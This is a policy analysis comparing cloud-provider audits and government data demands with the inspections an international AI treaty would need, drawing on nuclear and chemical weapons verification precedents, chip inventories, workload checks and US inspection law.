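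- **Google** receives about 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers 80% of them. The others mostly fail because the content has gone, the account has closed or the request contains a mistake.

These numbers do not show which company resists most, because Google counted French requests of every kind, while the other two described disclosures of particular customers' data to foreign authorities. AWS's statement also leaves out individuals. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the committee, doubted that a company could publish exact totals when some American demands are secret. AWS replied that its figures cover every type of demand. Google said American rules let it report intelligence demands only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

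The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether the companies would have to hand over French data once they had lost every appeal. Microsoft and AWS would not say yes or no. Google Cloud said it cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Chatelain took Microsoft's and AWS's evasions as a yes, which agrees with what Carniaux had told the Senate.

### Data the provider cannot read

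Both companies also repeatedly argued that they often could not read the data. Arnaud David of AWS told the committee that a company can hand over only what it can technically access. The hyperscalers offer sovereign clouds and several other ways to limit that access.

The simplest safeguard is encryption with a key that the customer keeps in its own vault or with another company. If an American court orders Microsoft to produce the customer's files, Microsoft can deliver them only in encrypted form.

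This works well for storage but less well for computation, because a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Someone who controlled the machine could then read the data from its memory. Confidential computing has the processor encrypt the memory that a tenant's program uses and keep the encryption key inside the chip. The processor can also send the tenant a signed description of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The tenant checks this description before releasing the key to its files.

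AWS's version of this defense is Nitro, a system built into its servers. AWS says Nitro prevents any of its own operators from accessing customers' data.

All these methods require customers to trust the provider or chipmaker, because customers cannot take the chip apart to check that it was built as described. Customers also have to turn on some of the protections. Where Microsoft holds the encryption key, it can read the data and may have to hand it over to a government.

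The protections that obstruct American prosecutors would also obstruct treaty inspectors. If a developer trained a model on Azure using confidential computing and its own encryption keys, Microsoft could not show anyone the training code, even if it were willing.

### Content and facts about the infrastructure

A provider that cannot read a tenant's files still has a list of its own accelerators, electricity readings for each building, and a bill for each tenant. David told the French committee that AWS does not know what its customers use its services for, but his colleague Julien Lépine said that AWS charges for some services by the millisecond.

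The hyperscalers defend these kinds of information very differently. In the Irish case, Microsoft handed over the account records but went to court to keep the customer's emails from the US government. It told the French committee that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has secure, read-only access to some of its own source code.

This suggests that providers would resist inspectors who count chips less than inspectors who read files, at least on customers' behalf. Billing records are harder to classify because they belong to the provider but describe its customers. The trade groups cited privacy as one of their objections to the 2024 proposal on identifying foreign customers.

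When Google trains a model in its own data center, it has no outside customer to protect and cannot claim that it lacks access to the workload. It would have to defend the training code as its own trade secret.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

Microsoft's investigation of a customer, Israel's defense ministry, was a test of how much a provider can learn without reading content. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds.

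On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit that use. The company opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in the ministry. The reviewers had not opened any of the customer's files. They had used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

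Business records were therefore enough for a hyperscaler to act against a government customer. But the first review, which also used the company's own documents and staff, had found nothing. The second review started from a specific allegation, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Treaty inspectors might likewise need a tip from an informant or an intelligence agency to know which of a provider's thousands of accounts to examine.

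The records also did not settle the central question. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that nobody in the investigation examined what the ministry had stored. Leaked documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, but it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the surveillance unit. Microsoft could end the service on strong suspicion because a company can choose its customers, but a treaty inspectorate would need firmer evidence before accusing a state of cheating.

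Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate. An inspectorate could likewise invite a tenant to explain an unusual bill and open its files voluntarily. The summary also cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Inspecting Azure alone would be of limited use if a suspected tenant could move to another provider.

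The provider's local staff may also know more than its headquarters. According to Israeli press reports cited by The Decoder, Microsoft looked into whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry was using its systems. An inspector who spoke only to executives in Washington State might have learned very little.

### Treaty questions that provider records could answer

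Large training runs should be easier to find in business records than surveillance was, because they use an unusual amount of computing power, whereas a terabyte of phone calls costs the same to store as a terabyte of holiday videos. The table shows how much an inspector could learn from a provider's records.

| Treaty question | What the provider could show | What this might reveal about a tenant |
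|---|---|---|
| How many accelerators are in the building? | Inventory and serial numbers | Little in a shared building; the size of the tenant's cluster if it rents the whole site |
| Could the building be running a large job? | Electricity readings | Little in a shared building; when jobs start and stop if there is one tenant |
| Has a tenant used enough computation for a banned run? | Accelerator hours on its bill | How much computing it buys, and when |
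| Was the tenant training a model or running a finished one? | Clues from hardware and network use | Something about how it builds or sells its models |
| What data and methods did it use? | Usually nothing | Its main secrets, if it opened its files |

Billing records would be most useful for ruling tenants out. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an H100 would need about 700,000 hours to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, equivalent to 1,000 chips running for 29 days. A tenant that bought only 20,000 H100 hours in a year could not have reached the limit on that provider's machines, regardless of what its files contained. The inspectorate would have to adjust the 700,000-hour threshold for faster chips and add up purchases across providers and company names, in case a tenant had split the work.

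A bill for two million accelerator-hours would not prove a violation, because the tenant might have used them to run a chatbot for millions of users. Unless the provider's technical data showed what the tenant had run, inspectors would need the workload checks that treaty proposals call for.

These records could harm a tenant even without any content. A rival who saw an AI developer's monthly hours could work out when the developer began training a new model and how large that model might be. The potential harm is greater for military customers. In the Israeli case, the location of some storage and the use of AI services helped confirm a newspaper report about a secret intelligence program. A foreign government with similar records about an American agency could look for the same signs.

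A provider could protect most customers' privacy by reporting only those whose use passed a threshold. Inspectors would then have to trust the provider's meters and customer list, unless they could check a sample of customers' bills.

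## How treaty verification differs from a compliance audit

Treaty inspectors could use a provider's inventories, meter readings and bills to check many aspects of compliance, but only if those records are accurate and cover every relevant machine. Auditors mostly check whether a company's records are accurate. Inspectors would also have to check whether anything was missing, and consider that the company and its government might be hiding it together.

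### Correct and complete declarations

Many arms control treaties begin with declarations, in which each state reports what it has. Verification then means checking whether the declaration is both correct and complete.

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs to make sure that states do not turn civilian material into weapons. According to IAEA training slides, inspectors verify correctness to give assurance that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and completeness to give assurance that it has no undeclared material.

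Suppose a country tells an AI inspectorate that it has three large data centers with 150,000 accelerators, all running chatbots. The declaration is incorrect if 5,000 of those accelerators are somewhere else or are training a banned model. It is incomplete if the country has a fourth data center.

The IAEA began to put more weight on completeness after it uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in 1991. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspectors should verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete, according to a timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021). An IAEA bulletin describes the reforms that followed, which ended in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. States that adopt this agreement give inspectors more ways to look for undeclared material.

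If a state applies an Additional Protocol faithfully, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state has remained in peaceful use. Hiroshima for Peace explains that the agency bases this on finding no indication of diversion, misuse or undeclared activity, which is weaker than proof that there was none. By November 2022, 134 states without nuclear weapons had ratified such protocols. A state can stop applying its protocol, as Iran did in February 2021 after applying it provisionally for five years.

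The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI treaty, are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so it has never required them to let the IAEA check whether they declared everything.

Auditors sometimes look for omissions, such as a server missing from the inventory. But the provider can legitimately leave a whole building out of the audit's scope, and the auditor has no reason to look for it. Under an AI treaty, leaving out a building full of accelerators would be a violation, and finding it would be part of the inspectors' job.

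### Hiding something together

A company that deceives its auditor risks lawsuits and prosecution at home. Under a treaty, the company's own government may have ordered the deception. The government could supply false customs records, classify the site, and threaten to jail any employee who talked. Even a company that wanted to be honest might have no legal way to help the inspectors.

Inspectors need evidence that the host does not control. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares three streams of information about each state: what the state reports, what inspectors collect themselves, and everything else, including news reports, satellite images and tips from other governments. Analysts look for contradictions among the three and reach a conclusion roughly once a year.

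An AI inspectorate could compare a country's chip register with its own counts and with sales records from chipmakers abroad. If sellers had shipped 200,000 accelerators to a country that declared 150,000, the inspectors would want to know where the other 50,000 were. Smuggling makes this comparison less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

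People who work on a secret project are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues say that states could set up interviews and whistleblower programs with relatively little preparation. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A project with 30 carefully chosen engineers might stay hidden for years, but one that also needed electricians, guards and cooling technicians would be harder to conceal.

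Treaty inspectors would also be less free to accept an unclear answer than FedRAMP was with Microsoft's GCC High. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what a cluster is doing, the operator must power it off, and someone must keep verifying that it stays off. A hyperscaler could therefore lose the use of a very expensive cluster without breaking any rule, because its systems were hard to verify.

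### Routine and challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out separate kinds of inspection for sites that states declare and sites that other states suspect.

WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes routine inspections as regular visits to declared military and industrial sites to check that the declarations are accurate. These inspections resemble audits in some ways. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells the officers who escort inspectors to clear up any doubts and to protect the plant's confidential information. A compliance manager at AWS has much the same job when an auditor visits.

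A challenge inspection is different because another state demands it. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that a member state can ask for one at any facility on another member's territory, declared or undeclared, if it suspects a violation. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable:

1. At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, the OPCW tells the host state which site they want to inspect.
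2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours, the host brings the inspectors to the edge of the site. The two sides may still be negotiating exactly where the boundary runs.
4. Within 108 hours, the host lets them in.

The host of an undeclared site could therefore have about five days between the notice and the first inspector's entry. The wait is usually much shorter for declared sites.

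Inspectors can sample air and soil for traces of a chemical weapon, and five days may not be enough to remove them all. But a data center operator could stop a training run and delete the logs in minutes. It could also send the model elsewhere over the network without anyone watching the gates noticing. Removing thousands of accelerators would be much harder to hide. A challenge inspection on this timetable could therefore work reasonably well for finding undeclared chips, but poorly for finding out what they had been used for.

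Scher and colleagues' draft shortens the wait to 24 hours and allows officials to inspect people as well as vehicles leaving the site, whereas the chemical convention exempts people and their personal cars. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

Each inspection would need the agreement of every member of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. This would protect an American cloud company from frivolous demands, but it would do little to reassure China about a suspicious building in Texas.

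### Managed access

The chemical convention also limits what challenge inspectors may see. Under managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate how to check compliance without exposing unrelated secrets. The host can remove papers from offices, cover sensitive equipment, or limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It can also take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

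The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, let an inspector look into a room from the doorway, or show that the room's power supply is too small for a banned training run. A SOC 2 auditor can ignore a locked room that the provider has left out of the audit, but a state that keeps treaty inspectors out of the same room has to satisfy them another way.

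The convention's list of protective measures includes covering computers and logging them off. This may barely hinder an inspection at a chemical plant, but at a data center the inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. An AI treaty would need its own version of managed access. For example, a technician could slide out a server far enough to show the accelerators' serial numbers while a screen hid the network cables.

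Workloads are harder to check this way because the evidence of compliance may itself be secret. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but doing so may make it less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Companies face a similar problem with trade secrets.

### Who does the inspecting

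The number of countries in a treaty would partly determine whether the inspectors visiting a hyperscaler came from a rival government or an international organization. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international organization 4.9% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international organization 47.4% of the time.

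The researchers suggest two reasons for this. Two countries can arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be difficult to coordinate. An accused state also has a harder time dismissing a neutral body's findings as political.

This history suggests that a treaty between only the United States and China would probably send Chinese officials into American data centers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a close precedent. Under it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors watched a Utah plant owned by the American company Hercules. But Hercules was a defense contractor whose own government had agreed to the arrangement, and Scher and colleagues point out that the inspectors could scan departing vehicles but not enter the sites.

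Scher and colleagues' draft combines the two models. An international technical body coordinates the work, but inspectors representing the United States and China must both be present at any site where a developer wants to run a training job above 10²² operations. They must approve the job in writing after checking that the code uses only permitted methods. They could not take data or storage devices away, but they would still learn a lot about how the developer trains its models.

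International inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide. An international inspectorate might therefore send fewer inspectors to a hyperscaler's data centers but monitor them by camera all year.

Staffing could be a problem for any inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who could understand a developer's training code could probably get a job with one of its competitors, so the developer would have good reason to worry even if it trusted the inspectorate.

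They also found that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. A hyperscaler might find this worse than the Chemical Weapons Convention's system, because a sudden rise in ordinary business could trigger an inspection.

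### Chip inventories, cameras and seals

Proposals for AI treaties follow the same division between correctness and completeness. Baker and colleagues would first check that a state's declared uses of computing are compliant, then that its known data centers have no unexplained computing and that the state has no hidden data centers. They consider only uses that involve thousands of chips for several months.

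Treaty verification begins with a chip inventory. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would still count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so a company could not report 1,000 chips as broken and secretly use them elsewhere.

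Krawec compares such an inventory to the itemized lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. A list for AI could include memory, network equipment and cooling systems as well as chips. She rates the idea as conceptually sound but not very feasible for now, because no international body has the authority to demand such a list.

An inventory can go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends checking a random sample of the listed chips and then watching them with cameras. The cameras would show whether anyone added or removed chips, tampered with them, or changed the connections between them. Inspectors could also put tamper-evident seals on servers.

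A hyperscaler's technicians constantly replace parts, so cameras and seals would affect their daily work. Someone would have to record each broken seal and explain it to the inspectorate. Providers already keep maintenance records for auditors, but an auditor normally reads a sample of them months later and does not approve each repair.

### Network taps and workload checks

Inspectors could find out what the chips are doing by using network taps, which Baker and colleagues propose for intercepting the traffic between chips. A secure computer would compare that traffic with the declared workload and report any discrepancy. Both sides would have to vet the taps, since a compromised one could be used to steal the model it was meant to monitor.

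Power meters are less intrusive but easier to fool. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a cheater might slow a training run by 20% to make it look like ordinary use of a finished model. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code once and recording the chips' power use while it ran. On later visits, they could compare new readings with that record instead of reading the code again.

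A more thorough method is to repeat some of the work. The operator would keep a register of every job on the cluster. Inspectors would choose some of those jobs and rerun parts of them in a separate data center that both sides trusted. Matching results would be good evidence that the operator had described the jobs honestly.

They would then add up the chip-hours. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million, 200,000 are unaccounted for. At the speed assumed earlier, a banned run would need about 700,000, so one month's missing hours would not be enough. But if 200,000 went missing every month, the operator could finish a banned run in the fourth month. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total, and it would have to cover all of a country's clusters because developers are getting better at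 spreading one training run over several sites.

Repeating a job would require the operator to send its code and data to the trusted data center, and no audit of a cloud provider requires anything similar. For a company such as OpenAI or Google, that code and data are among its most valuable secrets.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an alternative that requires no access to code. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would only need to check the cables and network equipment. However, the slow connections could also interfere with permitted work, such as generating video. A provider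 that rents the same machines to many kinds of customer would probably dislike this restriction more than the inspections.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not reliably verify compliance with rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. States would first need to install special verification hardware and build a data center that both sides could trust. Until then, a treaty would have to rely more on people in the data halls, and inspections would be more intrusive than they might later be.

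### Searching for undeclared clusters

Inspectors also have to look for computing that is not on any list. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need the suspected state's permission from those that don't. Another country can use satellites, customs records, financial intelligence, whistleblowers and data on electricity use without permission, but it needs permission to enter a building.

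Each method has weaknesses. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could put a data center inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or pump the waste heat into a large body of water. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit aluminum smelters, which also use enormous amounts of power, to make sure nobody had turned one into a data center.

Researchers disagree about how small a cluster a foreign government could find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers with roughly 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that searching for secret data centers might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but that satellites probably can't tell an AI data center from an ordinary one. It recommends tracking chips from the factory instead, since fewer than 20 facilities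 make the most advanced ones.

Scher and colleagues expect the search to take much longer for small clusters. They estimate that states could register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day, clusters of 100 after about 100 days, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. Even on optimistic assumptions about its speed, a 16-chip cluster would need about two years to reach the draft's limit, so the delay in finding it is less of a problem.

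Very little in the hyperscalers' experience with auditors resembles this search, in which a provider may have to show an inspector a building just to prove that it contains no accelerators. The provider would gain nothing from the visit, and the inspectors would learn about a site they had no need to know about.

### Opening 60 racks

An example shows how well inspectors could check a known site. A state declares that a building has 2,000 racks of ordinary servers, but the operator has put H100s in 5% of them, 32 to a rack. The inspectors open 60 racks at random.

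Each rack the inspectors open has a 95% chance of being unaltered. The chance that all 60 are unaltered is about 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5%. Opening 60 racks, only 3% of the total, therefore gives the inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack.

The result depends on how many racks the operator alters. The table uses the same assumed speed as before, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100.

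| Altered racks | H100s in them | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance that 60 random racks include an altered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 9 days | 95% |
| 20 | 640 | 45 days | 46% |
| 1 | 32 | 2.5 years | 3% |

A careful operator who wanted to cheat would alter 20 racks instead of 100. It could still finish a banned run in about six weeks, and would have a better than even chance of escaping a single inspection. Inspectors would need to open about 280 racks to have a 95% chance of catching it. They could probably ignore a single altered rack unless the operator had others elsewhere.

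The inspectors must also choose the racks themselves and open them before anyone can rearrange them. If the operator learns the selection the night before, the calculation is no longer valid. An auditor who samples visitor records uses the same mathematics but has less reason to worry that someone will alter the records before the check.

These calculations don't cover a second site that the state never declared. The inspectors could open all 2,000 racks at the first site and still have no chance of finding a rack at the second. A perfect result might not even be reassuring, because a state with a secret data center would have good reason to keep its declared one clean.

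### Four visits compared

The table applies the six questions from the start to a SOC 2 visit, an EU inspection under DORA, a US end-use check and a treaty inspection. The last column mostly follows Scher and colleagues' draft.

| | SOC 2 visit | DORA inspection | End-use check | Treaty inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the examiner? | The company, to reassure customers | An EU financial agency | The US government | The treaty's members, through a joint technical body |
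| Who chooses and pays? | The company does both | The agency chooses; the company pays fees | The US government does both | The inspected and requesting states both approve a challenge team; the leading members pay |
| What must the examiner find out? | Whether the company's controls match its description and meet the criteria | Whether services to EU financial firms are resilient | Whether exported goods are where the buyer said, and used as declared | Whether the state's declarations are correct and complete |
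| How much may the examiner see? | Records, staff and systems within an agreed scope | Premises, systems and data relevant to those services | Particular goods, or records about them | Chips and workloads at declared sites; limited access to suspected ones |
| Who receives the findings? | The company and its customers | The company and financial supervisors | The US government | The technical body, the United States and China |
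| What does refusal cost? | Lost sales | Daily fines, and possibly the loss of European banks as customers | Possible loss of American goods | Suspicion of cheating, and possibly sanctions |

An audit can still be demanding. A DORA inspector, for example, can seal a room, which may be a greater power than some treaty inspectors would have. Officials doing an end-use check come closest to treaty inspectors in how much they distrust the party they inspect, but they start from a known sale and do not have to show that the buyer's country has no other accelerators.

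Treaty verification also differs in who would see the results. Scher and colleagues would have challenge inspectors report only what was relevant to the agreement, but would also require the technical body to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. A hyperscaler would therefore have to rely on the inspectors to leave its secrets out of their reports, because nobody could remove them afterward.

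A provider that turned away treaty inspectors would also risk more than its own business, because other governments might conclude that its country was cheating and start building banned systems themselves. The provider's own government would have a strong reason to make it admit the inspectors, unless the government itself was hiding something.

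## Does accepting auditors lead to accepting foreign inspectors?

Treaty inspectors would have a harder job than auditors, but hyperscalers might still admit them more readily after years of admitting other outsiders. The familiarity thesis can be written as a precedent argument with five premises:

1. Hyperscalers already let outsiders examine their data centers.
2. Some of those outsiders work for foreign governments.
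3. Hyperscalers accepted them because of sales, legal duty, a narrow scope and confidentiality, and a treaty could offer the same.
4. Treaty inspectors would not have to see anything much more sensitive.
5. A willing company makes its government more likely to agree.

If all five are true, the companies' experience with auditors should make an AI treaty with inspections easier to reach.

### Auditors and foreign officials

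Hyperscalers admit outsiders, but they use SOC 2 reports partly to keep thousands of customers from visiting, and an assessor may never enter most of the data halls. Treaty inspections would not bring thousands of visitors either. Hyperscalers seem to prefer one thorough examiner to many separate ones, and a single inspectorate would fit that preference.

The second premise is also true, at least in law. European and British supervisors have legal powers to enter hyperscalers' premises, and a Chinese company that has to obey Chinese officials runs the AWS region in Beijing. But nobody has publicly reported a European supervisor using this power at a hyperscaler's site, and DORA requires the company's consent for an inspection in Virginia. The officials with these powers either come from friendly governments or can inspect only a separate cloud. The premise therefore supports only the claim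 that hyperscalers will keep doing business under a law that lets some foreign officials in. It does not show that they would accept officials from a rival government at their main sites.

### Sales, duty, scope and confidentiality

The third premise is more doubtful, because a treaty inspectorate would not buy cloud services. The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade with countries that did not join. During the Senate debate in April 1997, a supporter warned that American industry would face automatic trade restraints within days if the United States stayed out (Congressional Record, 1997). American negotiators had pushed for those restraints to put pressure on other countries.

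An AI treaty could use chips in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that countries without certified regulation of advanced AI lose the right to import the best chips. It also suggests that each government stop its own companies from accumulating those chips unless they accept oversight. The domestic rule would work better against AWS or Microsoft, because the governments that could cut off American chip supplies, such as Taiwan's, are unlikely to do so. But the US government would pass such a rule only if it already wanted the treaty.

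A legal duty is easier to create, because Congress imposed one on chemical companies in its 1998 act. The act, now codified in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, also bars inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the convention requires it. A similar law for data centers could easily protect pricing and personnel data. Protecting research data would be harder, because an AI developer's training code is research, and inspectors might have to read it to check a workload.

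The 1998 act gave companies unusually strong protection on confidentiality, which at first looks like the weakest point. Under the U.S. Code, a company that loses trade secrets through an international inspector can sue the US government for compensation. Once the company has made a basic case, the government has to disprove it. The person responsible for the leak faces American sanctions for at least ten years, and a foreign government that knowingly encouraged it faces at least five, though the president can waive the sanctions on governments.

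Suppose inspectors visit a cluster where an American developer trains its models, and six months later a Chinese company releases a model that uses the same unpublished method. The secret might have come from an inspector, a hacker or an engineer who changed jobs, or the Chinese company might have developed the method independently. The act allows a court to consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after an inspection, which would help the developer seek compensation, but compensation would not restore its lead.

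### The chemical industry's support

The chemical industry supported the treaty even before Congress passed these protections. Its main trade association represented 193 companies with more than 90% of American capacity to produce basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The association's president, Fred Webber, told senators that his members had at first shared many of the critics' worries, but had then helped write the inspection rules and put them through "live-fire tests over and over again", according to the Federation's *Industry, business support CWC*.

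This is probably the best American example of an industry accepting international inspectors. It suggests that hyperscalers would be more willing to accept inspections if they helped design them and tried them out first.

The drug makers' trade association also supported the chemical treaty, but in the same decade drug makers lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. They had long experience with Food and Drug Administration inspectors in both cases, so that experience cannot explain why they took opposite positions. The terms of each treaty and the secrets at risk probably mattered more. This supports the third premise, since negotiators can change a treaty's terms, but it weakens the broader idea that companies get used to inspectors.

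### What inspectors would have to see

What the treaty limits would determine whether inspectors see anything much more sensitive than auditors do. If inspectors only counted accelerators, they would need little more than the inventory that a FedRAMP assessor already checks. Hyperscalers also guard facts about their infrastructure much less closely than they guard customers' files.

But a list of chips becomes more sensitive as it grows. Each auditor sees part of one company's equipment, while a treaty inspectorate would hold a register for the whole country. A rival with access to that register would know where most of America's AI computing was and which buildings mattered most in a war. The Pentagon might strongly object to disclosing the full list, even if AWS would accept disclosing its own share.

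Checking workloads would be less like an audit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a chemical inspector asks whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. They add that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. A company that agreed to a narrow inspection might therefore face a wider one a year later.

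A limit on computation would avoid part of this problem. The fourth premise is then fairly safe if inspectors only count chips, and partly safe if they also read meters and bills. It is false if they have to read training code, because audits of hyperscalers do not routinely expose that code to foreign governments.

### Who decides under American law

The fifth premise links a company's consent to the state's. The United States has two agreements under which international inspectors can visit American companies, so its laws give some idea of how much a company's consent matters.

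The 1998 chemical weapons act starts with the company. Before each inspection, the government must ask the owner or operator for consent, which the company can refuse "for any reason or no reason," according to the U.S. Code. What happens next depends on the kind of inspection:

- **Routine inspection:** The government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It must show, among other things, that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the international inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly.
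- **Challenge inspection:** The government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show probable cause, meaning evidence that gives a reasonable basis to believe someone has broken the law.

The judge normally hears only the government's side, and a company that willfully obstructs an authorized inspection breaks the law. A reluctant company can therefore delay an inspection of a declared site, but it probably cannot keep inspectors out for long.

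A warrant could be harder to get for a suspected site. Suppose China asks for a challenge inspection of a building in Texas because satellites show a new 200-megawatt power supply. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, but owning a large data center would not be a crime, so a judge might also want evidence from a whistleblower or suspicious shipping records. American officials would apply for the warrant, and if they were hiding a training run there themselves, they could deliberately submit a weak application.

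The act also limits how often the government can use warrants for routine visits. At many chemical plants, the government must show that the site has not already had more than one routine inspection that year. A similar limit would allow far too few visits to AI data centers, because at the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the cap on training compute in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about three days. Inspectors who visited twice a year would need cameras or meters to monitor the site between visits.

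### What the government can withhold

Even a willing company cannot guarantee an inspection, because the government can limit or refuse one. The table compares the rules for chemical inspections with those for nuclear inspections under the US Additional Protocol, an agreement with the IAEA. It draws on the U.S. Code and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

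| | Chemical inspections | Nuclear inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Which inspectors can the US reject? | Any individual; no court can review the president's objection | Any individual, and all nationals of countries the State Department lists as supporting terrorism |
| Who goes with them? | An FBI agent on nearly every visit | US government staff at all times |
| Which sites can the US withhold? | Any facility, if the president determines that inspecting it may threaten national security | Activities of direct national security significance, and places or information associated with them |
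| What about samples? | No sample may leave the country for analysis | No environmental sampling unless the president makes certain findings and reports them to Congress |

The U.S. Code lets the president refuse a chemical inspection of "any facility in the United States", so the power covers routine inspections as well as challenge inspections. Refusing a challenge inspection would probably put the United States in breach of the convention, but an American company spared the inspection would have no reason to know or care about the breach.

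The ban on exporting samples would matter for AI inspections. The closest thing to a sample from a data center is a piece of training code, a log or a saved copy of a model. One proposed check has inspectors rerun part of a job in a separate data center that both sides trust. If Congress copied the chemical rule, that data center would have to be in the United States, where China would have less reason to trust it. Each country might need its own trusted data center, with guards from both countries.

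Congress worried about domestic officials too. The 1998 act bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from accompanying chemical inspectors, presumably so that treaty visits would not lead to fines for environmental or safety violations. Hyperscalers might ask for similar protection from their own regulators.

### The nuclear exclusion

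The national security exclusion in the nuclear agreement is even broader than the president's power under the chemical act. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told senators that the United States could invoke it "unilaterally and without explanation" and the IAEA had no right to question the decision. A 2006 law exempted from inspection all Defense and Energy Department sites of direct national security significance, according to the U.S. Code.

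This exclusion does little damage to the nuclear agreement. The United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons, so, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted, there was little for the IAEA to discover there. But if an AI treaty limited both the United States and China and let each exclude any data center by citing national security, either government could cheat by moving a banned training run into an excluded data center.

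The history of the agreement also counts against the fifth premise. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open civilian nuclear sites to the IAEA, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not require it. He wanted to show countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The government later accepted the Additional Protocol for much the same reason. It acted for diplomatic reasons, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that American companies' experience with regulators influenced it.

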